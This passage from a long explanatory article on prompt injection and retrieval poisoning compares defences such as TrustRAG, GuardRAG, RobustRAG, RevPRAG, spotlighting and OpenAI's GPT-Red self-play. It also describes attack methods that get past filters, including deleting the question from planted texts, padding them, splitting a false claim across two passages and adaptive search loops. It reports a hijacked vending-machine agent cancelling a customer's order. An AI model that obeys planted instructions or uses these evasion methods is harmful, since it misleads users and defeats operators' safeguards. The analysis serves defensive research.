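Two of these rows correspond to published results. Beam, with the added policy, had no failures in 560 episodes of the fixed test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are treated as a random sample, the result is consistent with up to 2.3% of all such scenarios being open to the same attackers. That is a good result, but it falls short of solving the problem.

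The 1% is an upper limit, not an estimate. The help desk's true rate might be 0.01%, but 300 tries are too few to distinguish the two. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tries without a successful attack. Programs can make that many, but skilled people probably can't in the weeks before a release.

### Why real attempts break the formula

The formula treats the 300 e-mails as independent results, but there are ten for each question. In the extreme case, where attacks on a given question either always fail or always succeed, ten e-mails provide no more evidence than one. The test would then contain only 30 independent results, and up to 9.5% of the company's questions could be vulnerable.

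Real systems fall between these extremes. In the competition, participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, an average of about 320 per scenario, and 0.5% of them succeeded. If the attempts had been independent and spread evenly, they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 35%. Failures clustered in the weaker scenarios, as in the Gray Swan test of repeated attempts described earlier. An attacker who finds a weak question can concentrate on it.

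Attackers also learn which attacks work and reuse them. One participant in the competition wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker's chance of success against the help desk might therefore stay well under 1% for weeks, then jump to 50% or more once he finds a text that works.

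The 1% ceiling applies to e-mails like the ones the testers wrote, and outsiders will write different ones. The competition's organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model to see whether their origin mattered. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the easiest targets, never worked on Opus 4.5. Testers who collect their attacks from a weak model will therefore get reassuring results on a strong one.

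The competition's public download is an extreme example. To avoid handing out useful attacks, the organisers released only 95, all of which had worked on Qwen and on none of the closed commercial models. That was responsible, but a company whose help desk runs on one of those commercial models would see almost none of these attacks succeed, because the organisers chose ones that had failed on those models. The organisers offer to run the full set for researchers who ask.

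Results for one model also vary widely between settings. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 on 0.5% of single attempts. VentureBeat reports that Shade succeeded against the same model in a coding environment on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards switched on. A company using the model in a help desk that reads customers' e-mails would have to measure the rate itself, because none of these results covers that setting.

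Some of these errors make a system look worse than it is. An ordinary customer has no prize to win and may not know that the archive feeds the assistant, so the true rate of successful attacks in use could be far below the rate in the test. The company can't tell from the test alone whether the true rate is above or below 1%, so it shouldn't treat that figure as a forecast.

### What testing is still good for

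Many faults take little effort to find and fix. Reflection tested its short policy on 11 models with the same planted message. The table shows how often four of the models carried out the attacker's goal.

| Model | First set of tasks: without / with the policy | Second set of tasks: without / with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 3.1% / 0.3% | 3.6% / 0.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% / 0.0% | 17.0% / 0.5% |
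| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% / 5.2% | 38.6% / 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% / 1.1% | 45.4% / 4.6% |

A company that released Inkling 1T without this test would have left it open to an attack that anyone could copy and that works more than 40% of the time. A paragraph of instructions removed most of that risk, and without an attack the model completed as many tasks as before. For Beam, this policy changed the number of completed tasks by about one in each set, which could easily be chance. These results don't show that the policy would stop an adaptive attacker, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* cites work in which such attackers easily got past defences with reported attack success rates of zero. Blocking known attacks is still worthwhile because many real attackers will simply copy something that worked elsewhere.

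Tests are also better at comparing two versions than at predicting the rate for either. If the help desk's attackers see more than a real customer would, they see more of both versions, so much of the error cancels. Anthropic could therefore report that Opus 5's largest gains over Opus 4.8 in its agentic safety tests were in resistance to prompt injection, whatever the rates may be in customers' use. The comparison is less reliable between models that behave differently. Beam and Muse Glimmer had equal results on the first set of tasks without the policy but very different results on the second, so a company that tested them only on the first set might have thought the choice made no difference.

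Finally, a test gives the company a baseline. Suppose it keeps the 300 e-mails, a copy of the store from that day, the exact versions of both models, the instructions and the filter thresholds. When the supplier replaces the language model, the testers can send the same e-mails to the new system in an afternoon. If 12 now work, the company knows something has become worse, and it can swap the old parts back one at a time to find which change was responsible.

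## Screening and combining retrieved documents

Suppose a red team e-mails the help desk a message that gives the return period as 90 days, and the assistant repeats it to a customer. To prevent this, the developers can try to keep the message out of the document store, remove it after retrieval, limit how much one passage can influence the answer, or check the answer before the customer sees it. A check on entry runs only once per document, but it can't compare the document with a question because nobody has asked one yet. A filter that runs after retrieval can compare a passage with the question and the other retrieved passages, but the customer has to wait for it.

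### Checks on entry

The simplest defence is to control who can write to each part of the store and to record where every document came from. The help desk could let only named staff edit its policy pages, keep customers' e-mails in a separate index, and answer questions about prices and returns from the policy pages alone. A planted e-mail could then never change the answer about the return period, however highly it ranked. But the company would probably still want to search the e-mails for technical advice, so an attacker could plant false advice there. An attacker who stole a staff password could also edit the policy pages.

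Developers can add a digital signature to each approved page, which lets the system check who approved it and whether anyone has changed it since. A signature does not show that the page is true or up to date.

A source's record can also make a later filter stricter or more lenient. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, work out the threshold from the costs of the two kinds of error. If p is the probability that a passage is planted, letting it through has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive. Once the source's record is included, blocking is the cheaper choice when

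p ≥ 1 / (1 + ρκ).

Here ρ is how many times worse a miss is than a false positive, and κ is the factor by which the source's record multiplies the odds that the passage is planted. Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad for the help desk as a false positive. For a source with no record (κ = 1), the filter should block any passage with at least a 4.8% chance of being planted. The threshold falls to 1.2% for a mailbox that has sent planted text before (κ = 4) and rises to 16.7% for a trusted member of staff (κ = 0.25).

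Attackers can deliberately build a good record for a source. In a simulation by Kumar and Sahaym, a source with a long clean record kept some of its advantage until reviewers had identified 19 of its documents in a row as planted, or three under a different assumption about how common planted documents are. The simulation doesn't show how well such records detect real attacks. The researchers' other experiments can't show it either, because the source labels in their data revealed exactly which documents were planted.

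Two automatic checks can also run when a document enters the store. A duplicate check compares each new document with those already stored and rejects near-copies. Directional Relative Shift (DRS) measures how unusual the new document's embedding is along directions in which harmless documents barely vary, and rejects the document if it is more unusual than 99% of the harmless ones.

### Filters between retrieval and the prompt

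A perplexity filter reads one passage at a time. It scores a passage of n tokens by its average surprise to a small language model,

−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the earlier ones. The filter blocks a passage that scores higher than 99% of harmless passages.

The RAGuard filter by Cheng and colleagues compares how predictable the text is in each half of a passage and measures the passage's similarity to the question. It blocks a passage if the result of any of three tests falls beyond that test's cut-offs, which are set so that 2.5% of harmless passages fall beyond them. Two other works share the name RAGuard: a benchmark of misleading documents by Zeng and colleagues, and a defence by Kumar, Nielson and colleagues.

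Other filters compare the retrieved passages with one another. The first stage of TrustRAG groups the passages with k-means, a standard clustering method, and removes those that are too similar. Its two cut-offs, 0.88 and 0.25, are the same for every store. RAGDefender also groups the passages, estimates how many are planted and removes that number of the most similar ones.

ReliabilityRAG filters retrieved passages by looking for contradictions. A model trained to compare two texts estimates the probability that they conflict, and the filter counts a pair as contradictory if that probability is 0.5 or higher. The filter then keeps the largest set of passages with no contradictory pair. If three planted e-mails give the return period as 90 days and one policy page gives it as 30, the filter keeps the e-mails and removes the policy page.

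Kumar and Sahaym tested all these checks on the same passages. For each question, they used five of the planted texts that Zou and colleagues released with PoisonedRAG for Natural Questions, and retrieved ten passages. They then deleted the target question from the start of each planted text and repeated the test.

| Check | Question included: planted texts missed / harmless texts removed | Question deleted: planted texts missed / harmless texts removed |
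|---|---|---|
| Duplicate check | 68% / 0.5% | 99% / 0.9% |
| DRS | 85% / 15% | 93% / 16% |
| Perplexity | 100% / 0.5% | 100% / 0.5% |
| RAGuard (Cheng and colleagues) | 19% / 6.5% | 76% / 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% / 15% | 7% / 15% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% / 2.5% | 17% / 12% |
| Contradiction filter (ReliabilityRAG) | 94% / 46% | 87% / 39% |
| Search for the question's own words | 0% / 2.5% | 88% / 2.3% |

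The filter in the last row checks only whether a passage repeats the question. The researchers included it to see how well such a check could do, not as a serious defence. When the planted texts included the question, none of the published filters matched it on both counts. The contradiction filter did badly in both tests, probably because the five planted texts agreed with one another and formed the largest consistent set.

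### The question at the start of the planted text

PoisonedRAG's black-box texts begin with the target question to rank highly, but this also makes them easy to recognise. After the researchers deleted the question, the retriever still returned 93% of the planted texts, down from 99%. The AUROC of the re-implemented version of Cheng and colleagues' RAGuard fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and its miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. In this test, an attacker could therefore get most of the planted texts past the filter with little loss in retrieval. In a store of millions of documents, deleting the question would probably lower the texts' ranking and reduce retrieval more.

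Researchers often evaluate defences with PoisonedRAG, but planted texts can have features that give them away. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 evaluations and found that at least eight used planted texts containing the target question. Another five used texts with a different giveaway, such as a passage repeated up to ten times or an unusual length. In one of those five, a simple word count separated planted from harmless texts with an AUROC of 0.999. Two used texts without the question, and the published material for the other six was too unclear to tell. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence used, so readers can't tell how much harmless text the defence removed to get its result.

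Only three of the 21 included a test with the question removed, among them Mohanty and colleagues' test of their three-layer defence. None of the three gave a false-positive rate.

Filters that compare passages rely on a different feature of PoisonedRAG, the similarity among its planted texts. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code of TrustRAG and RAGDefender on five harmless and five planted passages per question. TrustRAG removed 99.6% of the planted texts when those texts included the question and 98.0% when they did not, while RAGDefender removed 88% and 83%. The five texts are still similar without the question because they make the same false claim. These filters have no group to detect when an attacker plants a single text, as in CorruptRAG.

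TrustRAG can also remove too much. When it received only the five highest-ranked passages, with the question included, all five were planted for 86 of the 100 questions, and it returned no passages for 84. An empty list is safer than five false passages, but an attacker could stop the help desk from answering a question by planting five similar texts about it.

### Why a filter can rank well and still block nothing

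AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a filter's decisions also depend on which scores reach its threshold. Suppose a filter blocks any passage that scores 0.5 or more. In testing, it makes no mistakes because planted passages score about 0.9 and harmless ones about 0.1. An attacker then rewrites the planted passages, and their scores fall to 0.3. The AUROC is still 1 because every planted passage still scores higher than every harmless one, but the filter now misses all the planted passages.

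Kumar and Sahaym trained their own filter on several features of each passage, including its length, and tested it on medical abstracts. The planted texts were much shorter than the abstracts, so the filter learned to flag short texts and caught every planted text. When they padded the planted texts to a normal length with meaningless shuffled words, the miss rate rose from zero to 98.6%, even though the AUROC was still 0.953.

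Part of this failure can be fixed. With a threshold that removed 5% of harmless texts, the same filter would have missed 32% of the padded ones. In a related test, the researchers retrained it without the length feature, and it missed only 2.6%. But an operator would first have to know that the threshold had stopped working, and the filter was raising no alarms. The cost formula for the threshold does not solve the problem, because it assumes that p is an accurate probability, and the padded texts had a low p despite a high chance of being planted.

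A lower threshold helps much less if the ranking has failed. With the question deleted, Cheng and colleagues' RAGuard would still have missed 80% of planted texts at a false-positive rate of 5%. After the researchers both deleted the question and padded the text in the medical set, their own filter's AUROC was 0.503, which is no better than chance. However, these changes also weakened the attack, since the retriever returned only 18% of those texts.

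The study is a preprint, and several limits weaken its evidence. Seven of the published defences are re-implementations, and only TrustRAG and RAGDefender also ran in their original form. Re-implementation can introduce errors, as in an earlier draft, where a mistake in the DRS code made that defence appear to block 94.5% of harmless medical texts. The corrected figure is 3.5%. The tests used four document stores of at most 33,530 documents, one retriever in the main experiments and 40 questions per store.

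Kumar and Sahaym also propose a way to predict which tests are too easy, based on how many planted texts contain the question and how many are of normal length. The prediction was in the wrong direction for 40 of the 90 individual combinations of store, attack and defence they checked. They claim only that it works for whole stores, and they have data on just four. The evidence that deleting the question can ruin a filter is much stronger than the evidence that these two measures can predict which filters it will ruin.

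### GuardRAG and the suspicious group

A newer defence, *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), avoids one of these weaknesses. The paper also used texts released with PoisonedRAG, but its printed examples do not begin with the question. GuardRAG looks for a group of similar passages and needs no training or extra language model calls.

It first retrieves ten passages instead of five and removes near-copies. It then measures the distance from each remaining passage to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and finds the largest gap between consecutive values. Passages join the same group if the distance between them is within the midpoint of that gap. For example, for a question about the footballer Peter Schmeichel, five planted passages were each at most 0.36 from their nearest neighbour, while the genuine ones were all at least 0.61 from theirs. The midpoint was 0.49, so the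 five planted passages formed a group and the others stayed separate.

GuardRAG then gives each group C the score

S = cos(q, μ) · log(|C| + 1) · 1/(σ + ε).

The first factor is the similarity between the question q and the group's centre μ, and the second grows with the number of passages in the group. In the third, σ is the average distance from the centre, so a tighter group scores higher, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. GuardRAG removes the highest-scoring group that has at least three passages. It requires no minimum score, so it removes a group whenever one is large enough, even if nobody has attacked the system. The only safeguard is a limit on the joining distance. If the midpoint is above 0.702, GuardRAG forms no groups.

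With five planted texts per question, PoisonedRAG's black-box attack succeeded on 4% of questions in HotpotQA, 0.8% in Natural Questions and 8% in MS MARCO, averaged across six language models. GuardRAG removed 3% to 10% of the harmless passages. Jiao and colleagues then tried two attacks adapted to the defence, on HotpotQA with the open model Llama-2-13B.

| Attack | Success with no defence | Success with GuardRAG | Planted texts removed |
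|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 77% | 6% | 100% |
| Texts written as two groups, of three and two | 76% | 6% | 99% |
| Five texts chosen from 15 using feedback from the defence | 77% | 23% | 72% |

The second row is weaker evidence than it seems. GuardRAG removes only one group, so if the planted texts had formed two groups, at least two of the five texts would usually have remained. A removal rate of 99% implies that they nearly always ended up in the same group. The attack in the third row did separate some of them, but it had only 15 texts to choose from, so an attacker with more texts might do better than 23%.

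GuardRAG can also remove genuine passages when they agree with each other. For a question about which county Macungie is in, four correct passages were so similar to the five planted ones that all nine formed one group, which GuardRAG removed. The model still gave the right county, presumably because it had learned it in training, but training would not help with a question about a company's own returns policy. When the researchers added paraphrases of correct passages without an attack, GuardRAG removed 36% of the harmless passages and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. GuardRAG might therefore delete passages that a company adds to support correct answers, a defense that worked well against poisoning in the RAG Security Bench.

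A group needs at least three passages, so one or two planted texts can't form one on their own. But in the PoisonedRAG experiments, a single planted text was often enough for the attack to succeed.

### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, isolates retrieved passages from one another rather than trying to identify planted ones. The language model answers the question from each passage alone, and the defence then combines the answers. A planted passage can change the answer drawn from it but not the answers drawn from other passages.

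A simplified vote shows how this can lead to a guarantee. Suppose the help desk retrieves ten passages. Seven lead the model to answer A, one leads to B and two contain no answer. At worst, each passage an attacker plants replaces one that supports A with one that supports B.

| Passages replaced | Votes for A | Votes for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | A |
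| 3 | 4 | 4 | Tie |

In general, if A has a votes and its closest rival has b, A survives r replacements as long as a − r > b + r, that is, r < (a − b)/2. Here A has 7 votes and its rival has 1, so r must be less than 3, and A survives any two replacements. This holds regardless of how the planted passages are worded or what the attacker knows about the defence. Researchers call such a guarantee certified because it follows from the counting rule rather than from tests of particular attacks.

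The same reasoning gives a minimum accuracy under attack for a whole set of test questions. Suppose the system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, but the correct answer leads by five votes or more on only 50. An attacker who replaces two passages per question can't bring accuracy below 50%. The actual accuracy may be higher, since few attackers could replace exactly the right passages.

The guarantee assumes a limit on the number of planted passages among those retrieved, and an operator has no way to observe that number. PoisonedRAG's usual five planted texts would exceed a limit of two. The guarantee also assumes that the model's answer to one passage doesn't depend on the others and that the system counts "a month" and "30 days" consistently. It protects whichever answer would have won without an attack, so if seven old e-mails give the previous return period, it will protect the wrong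 answer.

A vote also needs several passages that independently support the correct answer. In the earlier help-desk example, only one of the five retrieved passages gave the return period. The other four would abstain, so a single planted e-mail that replaced one of them would tie the vote. The method works best for facts that many documents repeat.

Jiao and colleagues compared RobustRAG with their own defence, GuardRAG, using ten retrieved passages. On HotpotQA with Llama-2-13B, RobustRAG reduced the attack success rate from 74% to 33% when three passages were planted, but only from 77% to 62% when five were. With GPT-4o it made almost no difference, at 30% against 32% with three planted passages and 33% against 30% with five. These tests come from the developers of a rival system. The results don't contradict RobustRAG's guarantee, which covers only questions with a large enough margin,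 but they suggest that many questions lack one. RobustRAG took 12.0 seconds per question, compared with 7.7 for GuardRAG.

### A false claim divided between two passages

Most of the filters look for a passage that states the false answer, or for several that repeat it. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack in which the model reaches the false answer by combining two planted passages. Neither passage states the answer, and each looks harmless by itself. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash when two of the ten retrieved passages were planted.

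| Defence | PoisonedRAG | InceptionRAG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 88% |
| Filter based on the model's attention to each passage | 17% | 72% |
| Contradiction filter (ReliabilityRAG) | 20% | 57% |
| Language model that judges the passages | 9% | 48% |
| Filter based on keyword frequency | 3% | 41% |
| Clustering filter (RAGDefender) | 1% | 29% |

Every filter reduced InceptionRAG's success, but the best one still left it at 29%. On the other two question collections, its success rate with a filter ranged from 15% to 79%. The comparison with PoisonedRAG somewhat favours InceptionRAG, because its attacker may send the system up to 25 trial questions for each target and adjust the planted texts based on the results. Without those adjustments or any defence, InceptionRAG succeeded on 50% of Natural Questions. Operators could make such trials harder by limiting repeated questions or delaying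 the entry of new documents.

The attack worked better against the more capable model. Without a defence, it succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46% with Llama-2-7B. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to larger models' greater ability to connect facts from separate passages.

Isolation removes that opportunity, since the model never sees the two planted passages together. The researchers tested a majority vote over separate answers, which consistently lowered the attack's success rate but also markedly reduced accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page. The help desk would have the same problem if one page gave the return period and another said that it starts on the day of delivery, because the model would need both pages to tell a customer her last possible return date.

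A company could use the vote only for questions that one passage can answer, but the system would then have to recognise those questions. A multi-step question sent to the vote would get a poor answer, and a divided claim could still work if a simple question went through the ordinary process.

### Signals inside the language model

The last chance to catch the planted e-mail is when the model produces its answer. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) found that the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt, differ between answers based on genuine passages and answers that repeat an attacker's false claim.

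RevPRAG takes the activations for the last token of the prompt from every layer. By that point the model has read the question and all the passages. A second, smaller neural network converts the activations into an embedding. During training, it compares an example x with one from the same class, x⁺, and one from the other class, x⁻, and reduces

max(dist(x, x⁺) − dist(x, x⁻) + m, 0),

where m is a margin. The result is zero once the example from the same class is closer by at least m, so training pulls the two classes apart. To check a new answer, RevPRAG finds the nearest of a set of labelled examples, 100 by default, and gives the answer the same label. It flags the answer if that example is a poisoned one.

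Tan and colleagues report that RevPRAG detects about 98% of poisoned answers and wrongly flags about 1% of clean ones. On Natural Questions, across five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, it detected 98.2% to 99.4% and wrongly flagged 0.6% to 1.9%. If planted text were rare, most flagged answers would still be correct, as in the earlier filter example, so the company would need to decide whether to withhold them or have staff check each one. The company could not reduce the number of flagged answers by adjusting a threshold, because the nearest-example rule does not have one.

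The check doesn't alter the retrieved passages, so it can't delete correct evidence as GuardRAG sometimes does. But it needs the model's internal activations, which a company that rents its model through an ordinary service does not receive. It also needs labelled examples of poisoned answers from that model. Tan and colleagues made theirs with known attacks, including PoisonedRAG, and suggest collecting new examples as new attacks appear, which can only happen after someone discovers the attack.

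## Making the model resist planted instructions and limiting the damage

Developers can try to make the model less likely to follow planted instructions, and they can use ordinary software to restrict what it can read, send or change if it does follow them. For example, a customer's e-mail might get past every filter with an instruction to send anyone who has a returns question to an outside website. The model may still ignore the instruction. If it doesn't, the damage depends on what the rest of the system lets the model do.

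### Marking the untrusted text

The easiest way to help a model resist planted instructions is to change the prompt. Spotlighting, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists among Microsoft's defences, marks text as trusted or untrusted and tells the model how to treat each kind. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved passages. In the help desk's prompt, the customer's question would appear both before and after the five passages, so the attacker's sentence would not be the last thing the model reads.

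A company that rents its model can use both methods, because neither requires training. They also have little effect on the model's usefulness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as handling e-mail and planning travel. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of the tasks with no defence, 75% with spotlighting and 73% with prompt sandwiching.

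Markers help only if the model follows them. Repeating the request doesn't help much when the planted instruction is worded as a step in carrying out that request.

### Ranking instructions by source

Developers can instead train the model to give some sources more authority than others. OpenAI researchers proposed such a ranking, the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. Instructions from the model's supplier come first, followed by those from the developer and then the user. Text returned by tools, including retrieved passages, comes last. Training uses conversations in which instructions from two levels conflict, and rewards the model for following the higher level. Many training tasks use rules that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN.

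The model has to learn the difference between reporting a retrieved instruction and obeying it. It can't disregard every instruction, because a router manual is mostly instructions, and the help desk should tell a customer to hold the reset button for ten seconds if the manual includes that step. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CoDeL*, argue that models trained on a fixed set of obvious injections learn to recognise their wording rather than this difference, so they fail when a harmful instruction fits into a plausible series of steps and takes effect several turns later.

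Nothing outside the model enforces the hierarchy, and the model can misjudge where a text came from. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had trained to follow the hierarchy, against text that imitates a model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of these attacks. The attacks came through the chat, but a retrieved passage can imitate the model's reasoning in the same way.

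### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

A developer can also collect known attacks and train the model to ignore them. Meta SecAlign, an open model trained this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt to them. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

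All their attacks repeat the same cycle. The attacker proposes a text, scores how well it worked, selects the best attempts and uses them to write the next ones. The researchers ran this cycle in four ways.

- Gradient attacks use the model's parameters to work out which changes of wording would help. The researchers found these unreliable and used them against only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for successful texts. It makes five attempts in a session, seeing the response and score each time, and has 32 sessions per case.
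- A search program has a language model rewrite promising earlier texts, eight at a time, while another model scores the results from 1 to 10. It can query the system up to 800 times per scenario.
- People write the attacks themselves. More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the researchers used the attacks they thought most likely to work. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks. The tests of the first two defences in the top row and those in the third row used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

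| How the defence works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Changes the prompt | Spotlighting 99%, prompt sandwiching 95%, RPO 98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | StruQ 100%, Meta SecAlign 96%, Circuit Breakers 100% |
| Adds a separate detector | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Relies on a secret test | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel over 80% |

Because RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks and the tests differed, the rates can't be used to rank the defences. The secret tests in the last row check whether a document has changed what the model does. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the document. MELON runs the task again with a neutral request in place of the user's and looks for the same actions. The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and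 95% when they knew how it worked.

Static tests can make spotlighting and prompt sandwiching look much more effective than they are. The success rate of static attacks against these defenses was as low as 1%, but the adaptive search raised it above 95% on most models.

| Model | No defence: static / adaptive | Spotlighting: static / adaptive | Prompt sandwiching: static / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
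| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 21% / 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 25% / 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% / 96% | 1% / 99% | 4% / 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 75% | 0% / 47% | 0% / 69% |

The 1% came from combining spotlighting with Meta SecAlign, which already resisted 95% of the static attacks on its own. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting had little effect even on the static attacks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt-based defences add no robustness, but GPT-5 Mini may be an exception, since spotlighting lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs. The researchers expect a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well.

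When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with spotlighting, it typically needed only 14 queries. Unlike the search program, a customer e-mailing the help desk couldn't see what the model did after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignore such obstacles because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort that takes. An attacker might get round this obstacle by renting the same model, building an imitation of the help desk and perfecting the text there.

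The human participants broke all 40 of their challenges, although most individual attempts failed. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, at least one person succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69%. The best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. People's success rate against spotlighting ranged from under 1% of submissions for GPT-5 Mini to 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For four of the six models, the rate was higher with spotlighting than without it. That could reflect who attempted which challenge, but it is not evidence that spotlighting works.

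The detectors also reduced the share of tasks the model completed. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's tasks without a detector but only 39% with PIGuard, which resisted the adaptive search best. It completed 59% with Model Armor and 58% with MELON. With PromptGuard it completed 72%, but PromptGuard stopped almost none of the adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

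### GPT-Red's answer

Research on image classifiers suggested training models against attacks that keep adapting to them. According to Nasr and colleagues, this gave classifiers meaningful robustness against the kinds of attack included in training, while training on a fixed set of attacks failed. OpenAI was already moving in this direction. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find attacks on the company's browser agent. In July 2026, OpenAI presented GPT-Red, an attacking model trained alongside the models it attacked.

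OpenAI started with a copy of GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as it had used for reinforcement learning on its recent commercial models. Each round of training, called self-play, has six steps.

1. The training program chooses a task and one of several defending models.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an e-mail, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
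3. GPT-Red writes a text, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises. It then submits one final version.
4. Automatic checks reject a text that breaks the rules, in which case GPT-Red earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the text, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
6. The program scores both models, and training makes the rewarded behaviour of each more likely.

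The access rules are meant to resemble a real attacker's position. GPT-Red can change a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not the user's own instruction files. It is usually given the user's latest message and the original text it will alter or replace. It can query the defender a limited number of times, and sometimes receives a record of everything the defender did in response. It is often also given the probabilities the defender assigned to each token, which a help desk customer would not have.

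For prompt injection, GPT-Red earns a reward when a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing its original task, so it can't do well by refusing every request. GPT-Red tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks when it trained against one defender. Training against several made it search for weaknesses specific to each.

A smaller experiment gives the best evidence that self-play itself helps. Wallace and colleagues compared defenders trained against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could first test its texts on the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. Self-play improved robustness to unfamiliar attacks the fastest and the most. The experiment used a smaller model than GPT-5.6 and tested direct injections, which arrive in the chat.

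GPT-Red also worked outside its training tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the system found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a replica of the public competition, compared with 13% for human participants. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It refined its attack text in a simulation and then used it on the real agent, which cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new product to sell at that price and cancelled another customer's order.

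### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks written by GPT-Red and kept other attacks for testing. It used the weaker half of one collection for training and the stronger half for testing. It also held back a dataset from each main area of use, such as web search, and all the data for agentic coding.

| Held-out test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's stronger attacks and the held-out datasets and coding tasks | Resisted over 50% in every test, and 89% in the best |
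| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | None succeeded, after researchers corrected one grading error |
| Direct attacks that imitate the model's reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

Only the last row compares GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1. For indirect injection, the kind that matters most to the help desk, the published comparison begins with GPT-5.3, and the attack success rate falls with each later model. GPT-5.6 also differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways besides its training against GPT-Red, so self-play may not explain all of the improvement.

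OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, averaged over a broad set of attacks. On attacks that imitate the model's reasoning, GPT-5.6 failed 4.1% of the time, about 80 times as often. The 0.05% rate also comes from tests with an attacker whose methods were part of the model's training.

In both publications, the developer tested its own model, mostly with its own attacker. OpenAI also reports, from its own measurements, that the training did not harm the model's other abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

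Similar training may also work on a smaller scale. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which a simulated attacker earns extra reward for varied attacks, and the defending model learns to base its decisions on the user's task instead of the retrieved text. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, and average success rates for the two models tested were 2.9% and 3.8%. These results again come from the developers' own tests, and the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in their own developers' tests.

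### What a rival measured

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, its report on the model's safety tests, includes results for OpenAI's models on the Gray Swan benchmark. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks written by people. The success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, almost the same as the 20.8% against GPT-5.5. Attacks succeeded more often against the smaller GPT-5.6 models, at 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

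This is a much smaller improvement than OpenAI's tests suggest. One possible reason is that OpenAI had already used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train GPT-5.5. Another is that the benchmark's creators selected attacks that worked on many models, while GPT-5.6 had learned mainly from one program's attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack from the 2025 competition but not all of these newer ones. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, helped build the benchmark, but so did Gray Swan, other developers and the British and American government institutes.

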